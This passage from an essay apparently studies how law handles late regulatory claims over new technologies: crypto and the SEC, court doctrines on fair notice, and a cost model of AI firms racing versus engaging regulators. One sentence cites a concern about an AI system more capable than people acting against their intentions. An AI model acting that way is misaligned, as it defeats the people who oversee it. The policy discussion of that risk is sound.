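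YouNow explained that it often needed permission to change its product, and that no American exchange could list Props because the token was now officially a security. Ketsal's *Props for the "Reg A" Reality* similarly reports that holders of lawfully issued tokens were largely unable to sell them. Existing crypto exchanges couldn't trade registered tokens without registering themselves, and the few registered venues had hardly any buyers. Meanwhile, an unregistered competitor could list its token on Coinbase within weeks.

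Firms could register tokens, as the SEC said, but they were right that doing so was usually pointless. The agency approved some intermediaries, including Prometheum, which won approval in 2023 as a special kind of broker for crypto securities but had almost nothing to trade. Still, the firms exaggerated when they implied that nobody could comply with any of the law. A start-up that sells tokens to raise money can publish accounts and describe its plans, and investors in The DAO would have benefited from both.

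### FTX courted Washington from the Bahamas

FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. It had lent billions of dollars in customer deposits to a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

FTX seems at first to be an argument against early engagement, because no crypto firm had worked harder at it. Bankman-Fried testified to Congress, gave about $40 million to political causes before the 2022 elections, and promoted a Senate bill that would have given the CFTC authority over much of the crypto market. Many lawmakers considered him the responsible face of the industry.

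Sam Bankman-Fried was helping to shape future rules, but no American agency supervised the FTX exchange that held most of its customers' money. FTX ran that exchange from the Bahamas and officially closed it to Americans. Bankman-Fried's friendly meetings with senators did not give anyone access to the exchange's books.

One part of the FTX group did have a federal supervisor. LedgerX, a small American derivatives exchange, was already regulated by the CFTC when FTX bought it in 2021. CFTC rules required LedgerX to keep customers' property separate from its own, and the agency could check that it did. When the rest of the group collapsed, LedgerX stayed solvent and still had its customers' money, and the bankrupt estate sold it as an operating business in 2023. Japanese law also required FTX to keep customers' deposits separate, and customers in Japan could withdraw their money starting in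 February 2023, long before most other FTX customers.

LedgerX is an imperfect test of supervision because it was a safer business than the main exchange. It was small, and its customers had to put up the full amount they could lose. FTX had asked the CFTC to let LedgerX handle riskier trades with borrowed money, but FTX failed while the application was pending. Even so, the same owners ran both businesses, and customers' money went missing in the one without an American supervisor.

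FTX's collapse seems to have hardened the SEC's stance towards exchanges. A month later Gensler warned that the "runway" was getting shorter for firms that didn't comply, and in 2023 the agency began suing exchanges. It had been investigating Coinbase before FTX failed, so the collapse didn't start that case. But the collapse probably increased the regulatory pressure on Coinbase, even though the SEC did not accuse Coinbase of misusing its customers' money. The fatal Tesla crash probably had a similar effect on comma.ai.

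### The SEC changes its mind

Gensler left office on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the SEC set up a task force on crypto rules the next day. On 27 February the SEC dropped the Coinbase case for good, without a fine or any change to Coinbase's business. It said it did so to help reform its approach to crypto, not because of any view of the merits. It dropped cases against other exchanges, including Kraken and Binance, over the following months. In August 2025 the SEC and Ripple ended their appeals, leaving the split ruling and the $125 million fine in place.

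In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which covers stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back them fully with safe assets such as cash and short-term government debt, and a stablecoin that meets the act's conditions is not a security.

Congress left the wider question of which tokens are securities, and which agency oversees the rest, to a second bill, the CLARITY Act. It passed the House the same month but stalled in the Senate on 15 September 2026, with 49 of the 60 votes it needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The bill will die if it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks a Democratic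 rewrite is more likely than passage before then.

PYMNTS's *Crypto's DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) describes banks and crypto firms turning to the agencies for answers that Congress didn't provide. The SEC had already proposed rules on 18 August 2026 of the kind that Coinbase wanted in 2022. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) explains that they would exempt two kinds of token sale from registration, one of up to $5 million over four years and another of up to $75 million. The rules appear to have still been a proposal in early December.

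They also include a safe harbour. According to Davis Polk, an issuer that has finished or permanently stopped the essential work it promised to investors could certify this publicly, and its token would no longer be subject to the investment contract. Hiro's board made much the same decision on its own in 2021, which led to an inquiry.

The proposal doesn't solve the problem YouNow couldn't overcome. *A New Path to Launch, but Where to Trade* (Sibbitt and Rubin, 2026) points out that a token sold under the new exemptions would remain a security until its investment contract ended, and exchanges would still have to register to trade it.

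### What the holdouts gained

A crypto firm in late 2026 would have little reason to regret not registering in 2019. YouNow spent two years getting approval and still lost its token. Coinbase refused to register and kept trading until the SEC dropped its case. Even Ripple, which lost half its case, continued to sell XRP.

But both companies could afford years of litigation. LBRY, a small video-sharing company, also fought the SEC over its token, lost in November 2022 and shut down the next year. The court eventually fined it only about $112,000, but by then legal costs and other debts had ruined the company.

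The holdouts also spent heavily on politics. Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of the roughly $200 million that Fairshake, a group supporting crypto-friendly candidates, raised around the 2024 elections. This is an unusually visible example of the entrenchment Wansley describes. The start-ups the SEC faced in 2017 mostly settled, but by 2024 the industry could help choose the lawmakers who oversee the agency. Nobody can show that the money changed the SEC's policy, since Trump had his own reasons to court crypto voters and might have won without them.

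A firm that took this as a reason to ignore regulators would be betting on the next election as well as the courts. If Trump had lost the 2024 election, Coinbase would probably still be defending itself in a case where the trial judge had mostly sided with the SEC. The SEC can't bring the same charges again, but a future chair could withdraw the agency's new guidance, and states have their own securities laws. Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase under state law in April 2025, seven weeks after the SEC dropped its case.

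## When do courts accept a late claim of authority?

American courts tend to accept a late claim of authority when the statute's wording covers the product and the agency only wants the firm to comply from now on. They are much less willing to let an agency punish a firm for sales made before it could have known how the agency read the law. A case can raise up to five issues: whether the statute covers the product, whether the agency may make policy through individual cases, whether it may apply that policy to past conduct, whether the firm had fair notice, and who may impose the penalty.

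Suppose a firm has sold an AI counselling app for six years. The medical device regulator has known about the app all along but has never contacted the firm, brought a case over a similar product or published its views on such apps. Then a user dies after following the app's advice. The regulator declares that the app has been an unapproved medical device since its launch, tells the firm to seek approval, and demands penalties for all earlier sales.

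### Does the statute cover the product?

For forty years after the 1984 decision in *Chevron*, judges had to defer to agencies on unclear statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the ruling that weakened the FDA's case over laboratory tests. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept to it ever since, but an agency making a late claim can rarely meet either condition.

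In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over junk faxes, the Supreme Court made it easier to bring a late challenge to an agency's interpretation of a statute. It held that a trial court can reject the FCC's interpretation even if nobody challenged it within the 60 days the law allows.

Judges are also suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an old statute. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over tobacco, reasoning that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), noting that the agency had disavowed this power since its inception. The statute's definitions arguably covered tobacco, since they include products intended to affect how the body works. But Congress had passed several tobacco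 laws over 35 years without giving the FDA a role. The majority also thought that if the FDA had jurisdiction, it would have to ban such a dangerous product, which Congress clearly did not want.

The U.S. Supreme Court was similarly suspicious of a claim by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). The EPA had read "air pollutant" in a permit programme to include greenhouse gases, which would have extended the programme to millions of small sources such as hotels and office buildings. The Court refused to accept this "unheralded" power. It still let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases from plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. Those plants produced 83 percent of the country's greenhouse gases from fixed sources, close to the 86 percent the EPA had been aiming for.

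In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the agency's plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The agency had relied on a provision that, the Court noted, it had used only a handful of times since 1970. The Court applied what it called the *major questions doctrine*, which requires an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. A Cato Institute commentary, also titled *West Virginia v. EPA*, complained that the opinion gave lower courts little guidance.

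The standing of the major questions doctrine became less certain in February 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concluded that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". This may be too strong for domestic regulation, because the three dissenters argued for a foreign affairs exception and did not reject the doctrine itself.

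No president had ever found a tariff power in the 1977 law, and all six justices in the majority also agreed that this was "strong evidence that it does not exist", a point that matters more for late claims.

Two recent gun cases suggest that the wording of a statute still matters more than the timing of a claim. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed about 60 people using rifles with bump stocks, which let a rifle fire very rapidly. The federal firearms agency then reversed its position and declared that bump stocks were machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court disagreed, because the statute defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", and with a bump stock the trigger still resets between shots.

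But in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) the Court voted 7–2 to uphold the same agency's 2022 rule that some kits for assembling guns at home are firearms under a 1968 statute. Police had sent the agency about 1,600 of these hard-to-trace guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The agency won because the statute covers anything that "may readily be converted" into a working gun, and a beginner had assembled one kit in 21 minutes.

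A court might rule either way on the counselling app. If the agency's statute were the FDA's, the firm would point out that the statute's definition of a device lists physical objects. The agency would reply that in 2016 Congress exempted certain kinds of software from the definition, which makes little sense unless the definition covers other software. One exemption is for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a condition. The agency would therefore have a good case if the firm had advertised the app as a treatment for depression, and a much weaker one if it had advertised the app as a friend to talk to. A claim of authority over one kind of app probably wouldn't count as a major question, but a claim that every general-purpose chatbot is a medical device might.

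### Making policy one case at a time

The firm might also argue that the agency should have written a rule before taking anyone to court, as crypto firms did with the SEC. This argument usually fails because of *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947).

The managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganising. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares into shares of the new company, although no rule had prohibited the purchases. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, reasoning that an agency can't foresee every problem and so must be free to choose between writing a general rule and deciding individual cases.

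The Court recognised that a new principle announced in a case applies to things people have already done. It told judges to weigh the harm of applying the principle retroactively against the harm of a result that defeats the statute's purpose. Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that the agency was deciding the managers' case without any law to apply.

*Chenery* gives the agency in the example permission to announce its view of counselling apps by bringing a case against this one firm.

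### Reaching back to earlier sales

If the agency wrote a rule instead, it generally couldn't apply the rule to the past. In 1981 the health department changed how it calculated Medicare payments, but a court struck the change down because the department had skipped the required procedure. In 1984 the department reissued the change, backdated it to 1981 and demanded money back from hospitals. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency can't issue a retroactive rule unless Congress has expressly given it that power.

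Congress can pass retroactive laws, but courts presume that a new law does not attach new legal consequences to past events unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Barbara Landgraf had suffered sexual harassment at work, and while her case was on appeal, Congress passed a law letting victims claim damages. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that she could not use it. Similarly, if Congress responded to the death in the example with a new law on counselling apps, that law would not normally apply to earlier sales.

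A late claim avoids both obstacles because the agency doesn't present it as a change in the law. Judges can reject that description, as the appeals court did when it struck down the FAA's drone registration rule. When an agency uses a case to depart from a settled position, lower courts also consider how abrupt the change was and how heavily the firm had relied on the old position.

In any event, the agency could not seek penalties for the first year of sales, because federal law generally gives the government five years from a violation to begin a penalty case.

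### Fair notice

The firm's best defence to the remaining penalties would be that it had no fair notice. In the leading case, General Electric was disposing of old transformers full of toxic chemicals. The company rinsed them with a solvent and burned the solvent, as EPA rules required. In 1987 it started distilling the dirty solvent first, to reuse about 90 percent of it. The EPA read its rules as prohibiting this and fined the company $25,000.

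In *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the EPA's reading of its rules but set aside the fine. The court wrote that the case would have ended there if the EPA had merely told General Electric to comply. To punish the company, the EPA needed to show that a firm acting in good faith could have identified the agency's position with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's public statements.

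The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Hoechst Celanese Corporation* (1997) shows how a single letter can end this defence. The EPA's rules on leaks of benzene, which causes cancer, exempted plants designed to use less than 1,000 tonnes a year. Hoechst Celanese counted only the benzene its South Carolina plant consumed, but the EPA counted the same benzene each time it circulated through the pipes, which put the plant at more than a million tonnes. The company had asked a Texas regulator about a similar plant there and received an exemption, and the EPA took no action after getting a copy.

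The court held that the company was not liable for the years from 1984 to 1989. But in the summer of 1989 the EPA's regional office wrote to explain its reading, and minutes of a company meeting that July showed managers understood it. The company was liable for failing to comply within 90 days of the second letter, sent in August. The company also argued that the EPA had never objected to its schedule for fixing the plant, but the court replied that an agency's silence very rarely binds the government.

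An agency's silence can still help a firm in other ways. For decades, drug companies treated their sales representatives as exempt from overtime pay, and the Department of Labor never took action against them. In 2009 the department began telling courts that the exemption did not apply. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court called this the kind of "unfair surprise" it had long warned against, and concluded that only acquiescence could plausibly explain the department's earlier inaction.

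In *Christopher*, the Court held that judges owed no deference to the department's new reading, then read the law for itself and agreed with the company, five to four. Firms sometimes overstate this decision, which did not hold that decades of inaction protect a company from liability. If the statute had clearly required overtime pay, the department's long inaction might not have protected the company.

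In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against Fox and ABC because neither broadcaster had fair notice. The FCC had decided in 2004 that a single swear word on television could be indecent, and it applied this new policy to programmes that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. It also fined ABC stations about $1.24 million for seven seconds of nudity in a 2003 drama. The FCC pointed to its 1960 statement about nudity, but the Court considered this too isolated and unclear to support such a fine. The NTSB was more generous to the FAA two years later, when it accepted voluntary advice as enough warning for Raphael Pirker.

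Under these precedents, the firm with the counselling app would probably escape penalties for most or all of its earlier sales. The main exception would be a statute so clear, and advertising so medical, that no official statement was needed. If the agency had written to the firm in the fourth year, penalties for the fifth and sixth years would be much easier to defend.

### Who imposes the penalty?

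An agency that wins every earlier argument may still be unable to impose a fine itself. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of civil suit that English common-law courts traditionally heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC had violated this right by using in-house proceedings to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could cast doubt on more than 200 penalty statutes.

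The Supreme Court limited the effect of *Jarkesy* in June 2026. After news reports in 2018 revealed abuses of mobile phone customers' location data, the FCC ordered four carriers in 2024 to pay a total of about $196 million. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld this procedure by eight votes to one because nobody has to pay a penalty the FCC orders, whereas the SEC could collect its fines directly, for example from someone's wages. If a carrier refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the whole case to a jury. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) reports that the decision was one of two in favor of regulators that day.

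The Congressional Research Service suggests that more firms may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. A refusal further delays a late claim and gives the Justice Department a chance to drop it.

It's unclear whether the firm with the counselling app could insist on a jury. Securities fraud closely resembles an old common-law claim, but selling a device without approval doesn't. The Court has sometimes allowed agencies to impose penalties themselves under statutes of that kind. The agency would be safest suing in court. A jury might hurt the firm, since the jurors would probably hear about the user who died.

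### Reasons to speak early and to stay quiet

These rulings give an agency good reason to claim authority over a new product early and repeatedly. A clear public statement takes little effort, preserves the power to fine firms later, and may lead courts to give some weight to the agency's interpretation of the law. NHTSA did roughly this with its 2016 bulletin on vehicle software.

An agency can claim authority early and still lose in court, as the FDA did after repeating its claim over laboratory tests for decades. Agencies might also respond by claiming everything that could conceivably fall under their statutes. A sweeping claim over "AI" would give a firm little guidance on what it had to do, and after *Fox* it might not support a fine.

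Firms benefit from an agency's silence, because each year of it makes past sales harder to punish and adds to the evidence that the statute never covered the product. A firm that expects an unwelcome answer has a reason not to ask whether the statute applies, because the answer would count as notice. But asking helped Hoechst Celanese. Its inquiry in Texas and the exemption it received there persuaded the Fourth Circuit that the company had reason to believe its own reading. The court left open whether a firm with serious doubts about its position has a duty to ask.

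A firm that stays silent gains much less than full immunity. It may keep the revenue from past sales, but the agency can still make it seek approval or stop selling. And because the fair-notice defence applies to government penalties, it would not prevent the dead user's family from suing for negligence.

### Consent, reliance and new dangers

The main argument for judges' suspicion of newly discovered powers is democratic. If an agency could find authority over tobacco or the electricity system in a few words of an old statute, unelected officials would settle questions that Congress had chosen to leave alone. Congress eventually gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes.

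Firms also invest and hire based on how regulators have been applying the law. An agency that could collect fines for decades of conduct it had tolerated would have frightening power over any firm it disliked. But this is a poor reason to exempt a firm from future regulation, because the danger lies in punishing past conduct, and the fair-notice rule already prevents most of that. The suspicion of new powers therefore has to rest mainly on the democratic argument.

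Critics reply that judges defeat the purpose of broadly worded statutes when they demand something more specific. The Supreme Court took this view in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held 5–4 that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under a statute mostly written in 1970, even though the EPA had denied having power over them. An agency may also ignore a product for reasons unrelated to the statute, such as being short of staff or having seen no sign of harm yet.

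Waiting for Congress can also do harm. The FDA rules that the Court blocked mostly restricted tobacco sales and advertising to young people, and they might have kept some teenagers from starting to smoke. Because they focused on the young, they would have prevented few deaths by 2009 from tobacco-related illnesses, which were killing more than 400,000 Americans a year when the Court ruled.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that under the major questions doctrine, Congress would need to pass a new law before the government could require AI models to be approved before release. They also observe that governments have usually acted after a catastrophe, and fear that this would be too late for an AI system that is more capable than people and acts against their intentions. If they are right about the law, no agency could set up general licensing for AI through a late claim,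 even after a disaster. An agency could still use an old statute against a particular product that fits the statute's definition, as the counselling app might.

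## When does it pay to deploy first and meet the regulator later?

Deploying first pays when a firm gains more from launching early than it can expect to lose by being unprepared when a regulator arrives. Courts rarely let an agency punish a firm for sales it made before it had fair notice, so most of that loss usually comes from halted sales, redesigns and recalls.

The decision has five parts:

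- the profit from launching early
- the cost and delay of early engagement
- the chance of a triggering incident
- the loss when a regulator claims authority
- the share of that loss that a prepared firm avoids

### A worked example

Suppose five firms sell AI agents that run the heating, lifts and door locks of office buildings, and no regulator oversees these agents. If one agent kept a fire door locked during a fire, the fire-safety authority would announce that its existing statute covers all five firms' agents.

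Each firm has a 4 percent chance per year of causing such an incident. The chance that none of the five causes one in a given year is 0.96 to the fifth power, or about 81.5 percent, so the chance of at least one incident in the industry is 18.5 percent. Over five years, that chance rises to 64 percent.

A firm can race by launching now without talking to the authority. It earns $500 million over the five years but loses $300 million if the authority steps in, because it has to take its agents offline and rebuild them. The firm can instead engage first and launch later, earning $400 million and spending $30 million on tests, lawyers and meetings. It then loses only $50 million if the authority steps in, since its agents need few changes.

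| $ million | Racing | Engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Profit over five years | 500 | 400 |
| Cost of engagement | 0 | 30 |
| Loss if the authority steps in | 300 | 50 |
| That loss times 64 percent | 192 | 32 |
| Expected result | 308 | 338 |

Engaging is worth $30 million more than racing. Racing gains a certain $130 million ($100 million in extra profit and $30 million in saved costs), while engaging avoids a 64 percent chance of losing a further $250 million, which is worth $160 million. Racing would be the better choice if the racer stood to lose less than about $253 million, or if the chance of the authority stepping in were below 52 percent.

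This calculation assumes that only the first incident counts and that it always leads to a claim of authority that survives in court. It also assumes that each firm's risk stays the same from year to year, is independent of the other firms' risks, and doesn't fall when the firm engages. A loss in the fifth year counts as much as a loss in the first.

Changing only the last assumption reverses the result. If the firm discounts future losses by 10 percent a year, racing is worth $349 million and engaging $345 million. Racing is also worth more if more than about one incident in five leads to no lasting claim to authority. That is plausible, since the Theranos scandal led to none.

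We can use the example to work out what leads a firm to make one choice or the other, but not to determine which choice is usually better for the firm.

A firm could also race for two years and then engage with the authority if nothing has gone wrong. If it still earns the full $500 million and ends up as well prepared as a firm that engaged from the start, its expected result is $364 million, better than either racing throughout or engaging from the start. Google did something similar with its self-driving cars in California. But the authority may be less forgiving of a firm that engages late. And if the authority gives an unwelcome answer, the firm has notice, as Hoechst Celanese did after the EPA's letters.

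### Paying for a rival's accident

Most of a firm's risk of regulation in the example comes from other firms. If one firm halves its own risk to 2 percent, the industry's yearly chance of an incident falls only from 18.5 to 16.8 percent, and the five-year chance from 64 to 60 percent. The five-year reduction is worth about $12 million to a racing firm with $300 million at stake, and the same to each of its four rivals if they are racing too. A $20 million safety measure that halved one firm's risk would then save the five firms about $59 million in total, but no firm would pay for it alone.

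Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds this free-rider problem in frontier AI. An "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including developers that had been careful. Safety research also has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to rivals, while the race for market share pulls money towards other work. Trout has an obvious commercial interest in recommending a carefully designed insurance mandate, as an employee of a company that underwrites AI risks. But the free-rider problem follows from how these costs and benefits are divided, and comma.ai and Coinbase both seem to have faced tougher regulators because of other firms' failures.

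Early engagement weakens a firm's financial incentive to reduce its own risk. A firm that has engaged loses only $50 million when the authority steps in, so halving its risk is worth about $2 million to it, compared with $12 million for a racer. An authority that examines the agents may find faults and insist on repairs. But if engagement consists mostly of meetings and paperwork, it could prepare the firm for the regulator's arrival after an accident without making an accident less likely.

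Firms have a stronger reason to be careful if the one that causes an incident loses much more than other firms do. Suppose the firm at fault loses an extra $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Halving its risk is then worth about $43 million to a racer. Customers can impose some of this loss without the law, by no longer buying a product that hurts them. Trout argues that insurers have less to add for accidents that hurt customers, and more for catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product, where the market gives firms too little reason to be careful.

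The number of firms also affects whether racing pays. With one firm instead of five, the chance of an incident within five years falls to 18.5 percent, and racing is worth more than the alternative, at $445 million against $361 million. The result is the same for five firms that all build on one AI model and can only fail together, because of a flaw in that model. When many firms can fail independently, each has more reason to prepare for regulation but less influence over whether it comes.

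### When a firm can't pay for the harm

A *judgment-proof* firm is one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have. They may therefore take too little care, and may also take up an activity they should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

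Suppose a racing start-up in the worked example can lose at most $150 million before it goes bankrupt. Racing is then worth $404 million, compared with $338 million for engaging. This assumes that the start-up has already paid out or spent its profits, since a firm with $500 million in the bank could cover the whole loss. The same limit applies to a ban, which can make a start-up worthless but can't cost its investors more than they put in.

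The liability rule affects how much a firm's limited assets weaken its incentive to take care. Suppose a firm with $80 million in assets has a product with a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A $5 million precaution would halve that chance, saving society $50 million on average. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, but this firm can lose only its $80 million. The precaution therefore saves it 5 percent of that, or $4 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the firm doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the care the court requires pays nothing. If the court requires this precaution, taking it removes the firm's entire 10 percent chance of losing $80 million, which is worth $8 million, so the firm takes it.

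Shavell shows that, in general, a negligence rule keeps firms careful at levels of wealth too low for strict liability to do so, although it too fails if a firm is poor enough.

A firm may also avoid paying because nobody identifies it or sues. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that this affects incentives differently from the judgment-proof problem. In the worked example, a racer that can lose at most $150 million has the same expected loss as one that faces the full $300 million but has an even chance of never being held liable. If each could redesign its agents so that an incident would cost only $200 million, the second firm would cut its expected loss by a third, but the first would gain nothing because $200 million is still above its limit. Firms that are hard to identify or sue therefore still have some reason to make accidents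 smaller, while firms that even the smaller accident would bankrupt may have none.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) conclude in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that lawsuits can't give a company a financial reason to prevent harms larger than its total value. Even a very rich AI developer could be judgment-proof if a catastrophe were large enough. They also think victims will struggle to prove what happened. For example, if a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

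These problems are part of the economic case for rules that apply before harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. For a new technology, these often conflict. The firm usually knows its product far better than any official, which favours liability, but it may be unable to pay or may never be sued, which favours regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone.

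A firm that expects regulation to come late may face neither regulation nor liability at full strength. It operates for years with no rules, and an incident big enough to bring in the regulator may also cause more harm than the firm can pay for.

### Growing too big to ban

A racing firm can also try to reduce what it will lose when the regulator steps in. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Some of them enter a market where the law is unclear or against them, grow until they are "too big to ban", and ask their users for help if officials object.

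The main example is Uber, which entered the taxi business when many cities limited the number of cabs. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap that would have slowed Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app that showed users the 25-minute wait they would supposedly face under his plan and directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan.

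Regulatory entrepreneurship differs from ordinary lobbying, in which a company seeks quiet access to officials. Uber wanted as much publicity as possible. Regulatory entrepreneurs also plan for entrenchment, whereas the entrenchment Wansley describes can happen simply because an agency is slow.

In the worked example, suppose a racing firm has so many devoted customers after two years that the authority would no longer dare to take its agents offline, and the loss therefore falls from $300 million to $150 million. Racing is then worth $354 million, which is more than engaging is worth. The firm also has a reason to grow as fast as it can in those two years, when it has the most to lose.

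Pollman and Barry (2017) argue that the strategy suits well-funded start-ups that can grow quickly, have mass appeal and are in close touch with their users. It works best against state and local laws, and in politics rather than in court. Our five firms don't fit this description very well. Office workers rarely know what software controls the lifts, and few would sign a petition for it. The strategy would suit the maker of a popular chatbot much better.

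A firm that is too big to ban can still be regulated. In 2018 New York froze new licences for most ride-hailing cars, though Uber kept operating with those already on the road. Growth can also increase a firm's losses, because recalling more cars costs more and a large firm has assets for victims to collect. Mid-sized firms may have the most to fear from late regulation, since they are rich enough to pay but not well known enough for voters to defend them.

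Users also have to stay loyal after the incident. They may defend a convenient taxi app against a mayor who wants fewer cars, but they would probably be slower to defend one after a series of deaths.

### Keeping the regulator away by behaving well

Firms can also make regulation less likely by restraining themselves before anyone forces them to. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this with polluting firms. The firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules, which takes time and money. If the voluntary cuts are large enough, stricter rules aren't worth the time and money to consumers, so they don't lobby.

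Firms can keep regulation away by making concessions to consumers only when it is moderately expensive for consumers to organise. If organising costs too much, consumers pose no threat and firms needn't do anything. If it costs very little, firms would have to concede so much to satisfy consumers that they would rather fight. Firms find it easier to keep regulation away when they can agree on a common standard, because otherwise each would prefer to leave the expense to its rivals.

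Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that, they say, firms could release without restriction at the time. American industry cut its emissions of them by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, which fits the theory that firms were responding to the threat of regulation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those states may differ in other ways. The federal government had also begun making companies disclose their releases in 1987, and embarrassment alone may have led some to clean up. But Maxwell and colleagues think disclosure added to the threat of regulation by making it easier for the public to organise.

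An accident probably has a similar effect. Millions of people learn of a danger at once and have a reason to act together. If an industry has done just enough to keep the public quiet, that may no longer be enough after an accident. Voluntary restraint mainly reduces the chance that a regulator steps in without an incident, which the worked example sets at zero. It reduces the chance of intervention after an incident only if the firms' measures make an incident less likely or persuade officials that the industry can handle the problem itself.

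In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, consumers are better off when firms prevent regulation, because they get cleaner air without having to fight for it. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) is less optimistic about voluntary agreements in which the government offers firms publicity and modest help for meeting environmental goals. Governments may turn to these agreements because political opposition has made stronger measures, such as pollution taxes, impossible, so an agreement may be a sign that firms face little threat of regulation.

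### When the prospect of late regulation makes firms careful

Some firms take more care because they expect to be regulated later. Whether a firm does so depends on the regulator's future powers, how the regulator will treat evidence of harm, and how well the firm can predict its demands.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare three kinds of regulatory power. In their model, a firm can pay for tests before launch to learn whether its product is good or bad for society, and everyone keeps learning from experience after launch. Without regulation, the firm earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so it launches immediately and never withdraws the product.

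Liability gives the firm a reason to withdraw a bad product, because it must pay for as long as the product stays on sale. A regulator could instead have the power to order a withdrawal once the evidence becomes bad enough. Henry and colleagues find that if testing is cheap, a firm facing this power launches later than it would under liability that led to withdrawal at the same point. A product launched with stronger evidence in its favour can survive more bad news before the regulator orders it withdrawn, so the firm gathers more evidence first. The third option, approval before launch, takes the launch decision away from the firm.

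NHTSA's power to order recalls resembles the second option. But the firm in the model knows in advance how much bad news the regulator will tolerate, while a firm that expects an agency to claim jurisdiction after an accident may not even know which agency it will be.

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a firm expecting a late claim, because its regulator can act only after launch. The firm must divide limited resources between developing its product and investigating whether the product is harmful. Anything the firm discovers becomes public. The regulator can fine the firm only with proof of harm, but it may be able to ban a product without proof if politics and the courts allow it.

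If people expect the harm to be small, the regulator leaves the product on the market while the facts are unknown. The firm then has no reason to investigate, because an investigation can only produce evidence for a fine. No combination of fines, bans and investigation budgets in the model changes that. Laboratories had a similar reason not to show the FDA their data.

The incentive reverses when the expected harm is large and the regulator would probably ban the product in the absence of evidence. The firm then has a reason to investigate, since it may be able to show that the harm is small enough for the product to stay on sale. But it gains from avoiding the ban only if fines leave it some profit, so a maximum fine discourages investigation.

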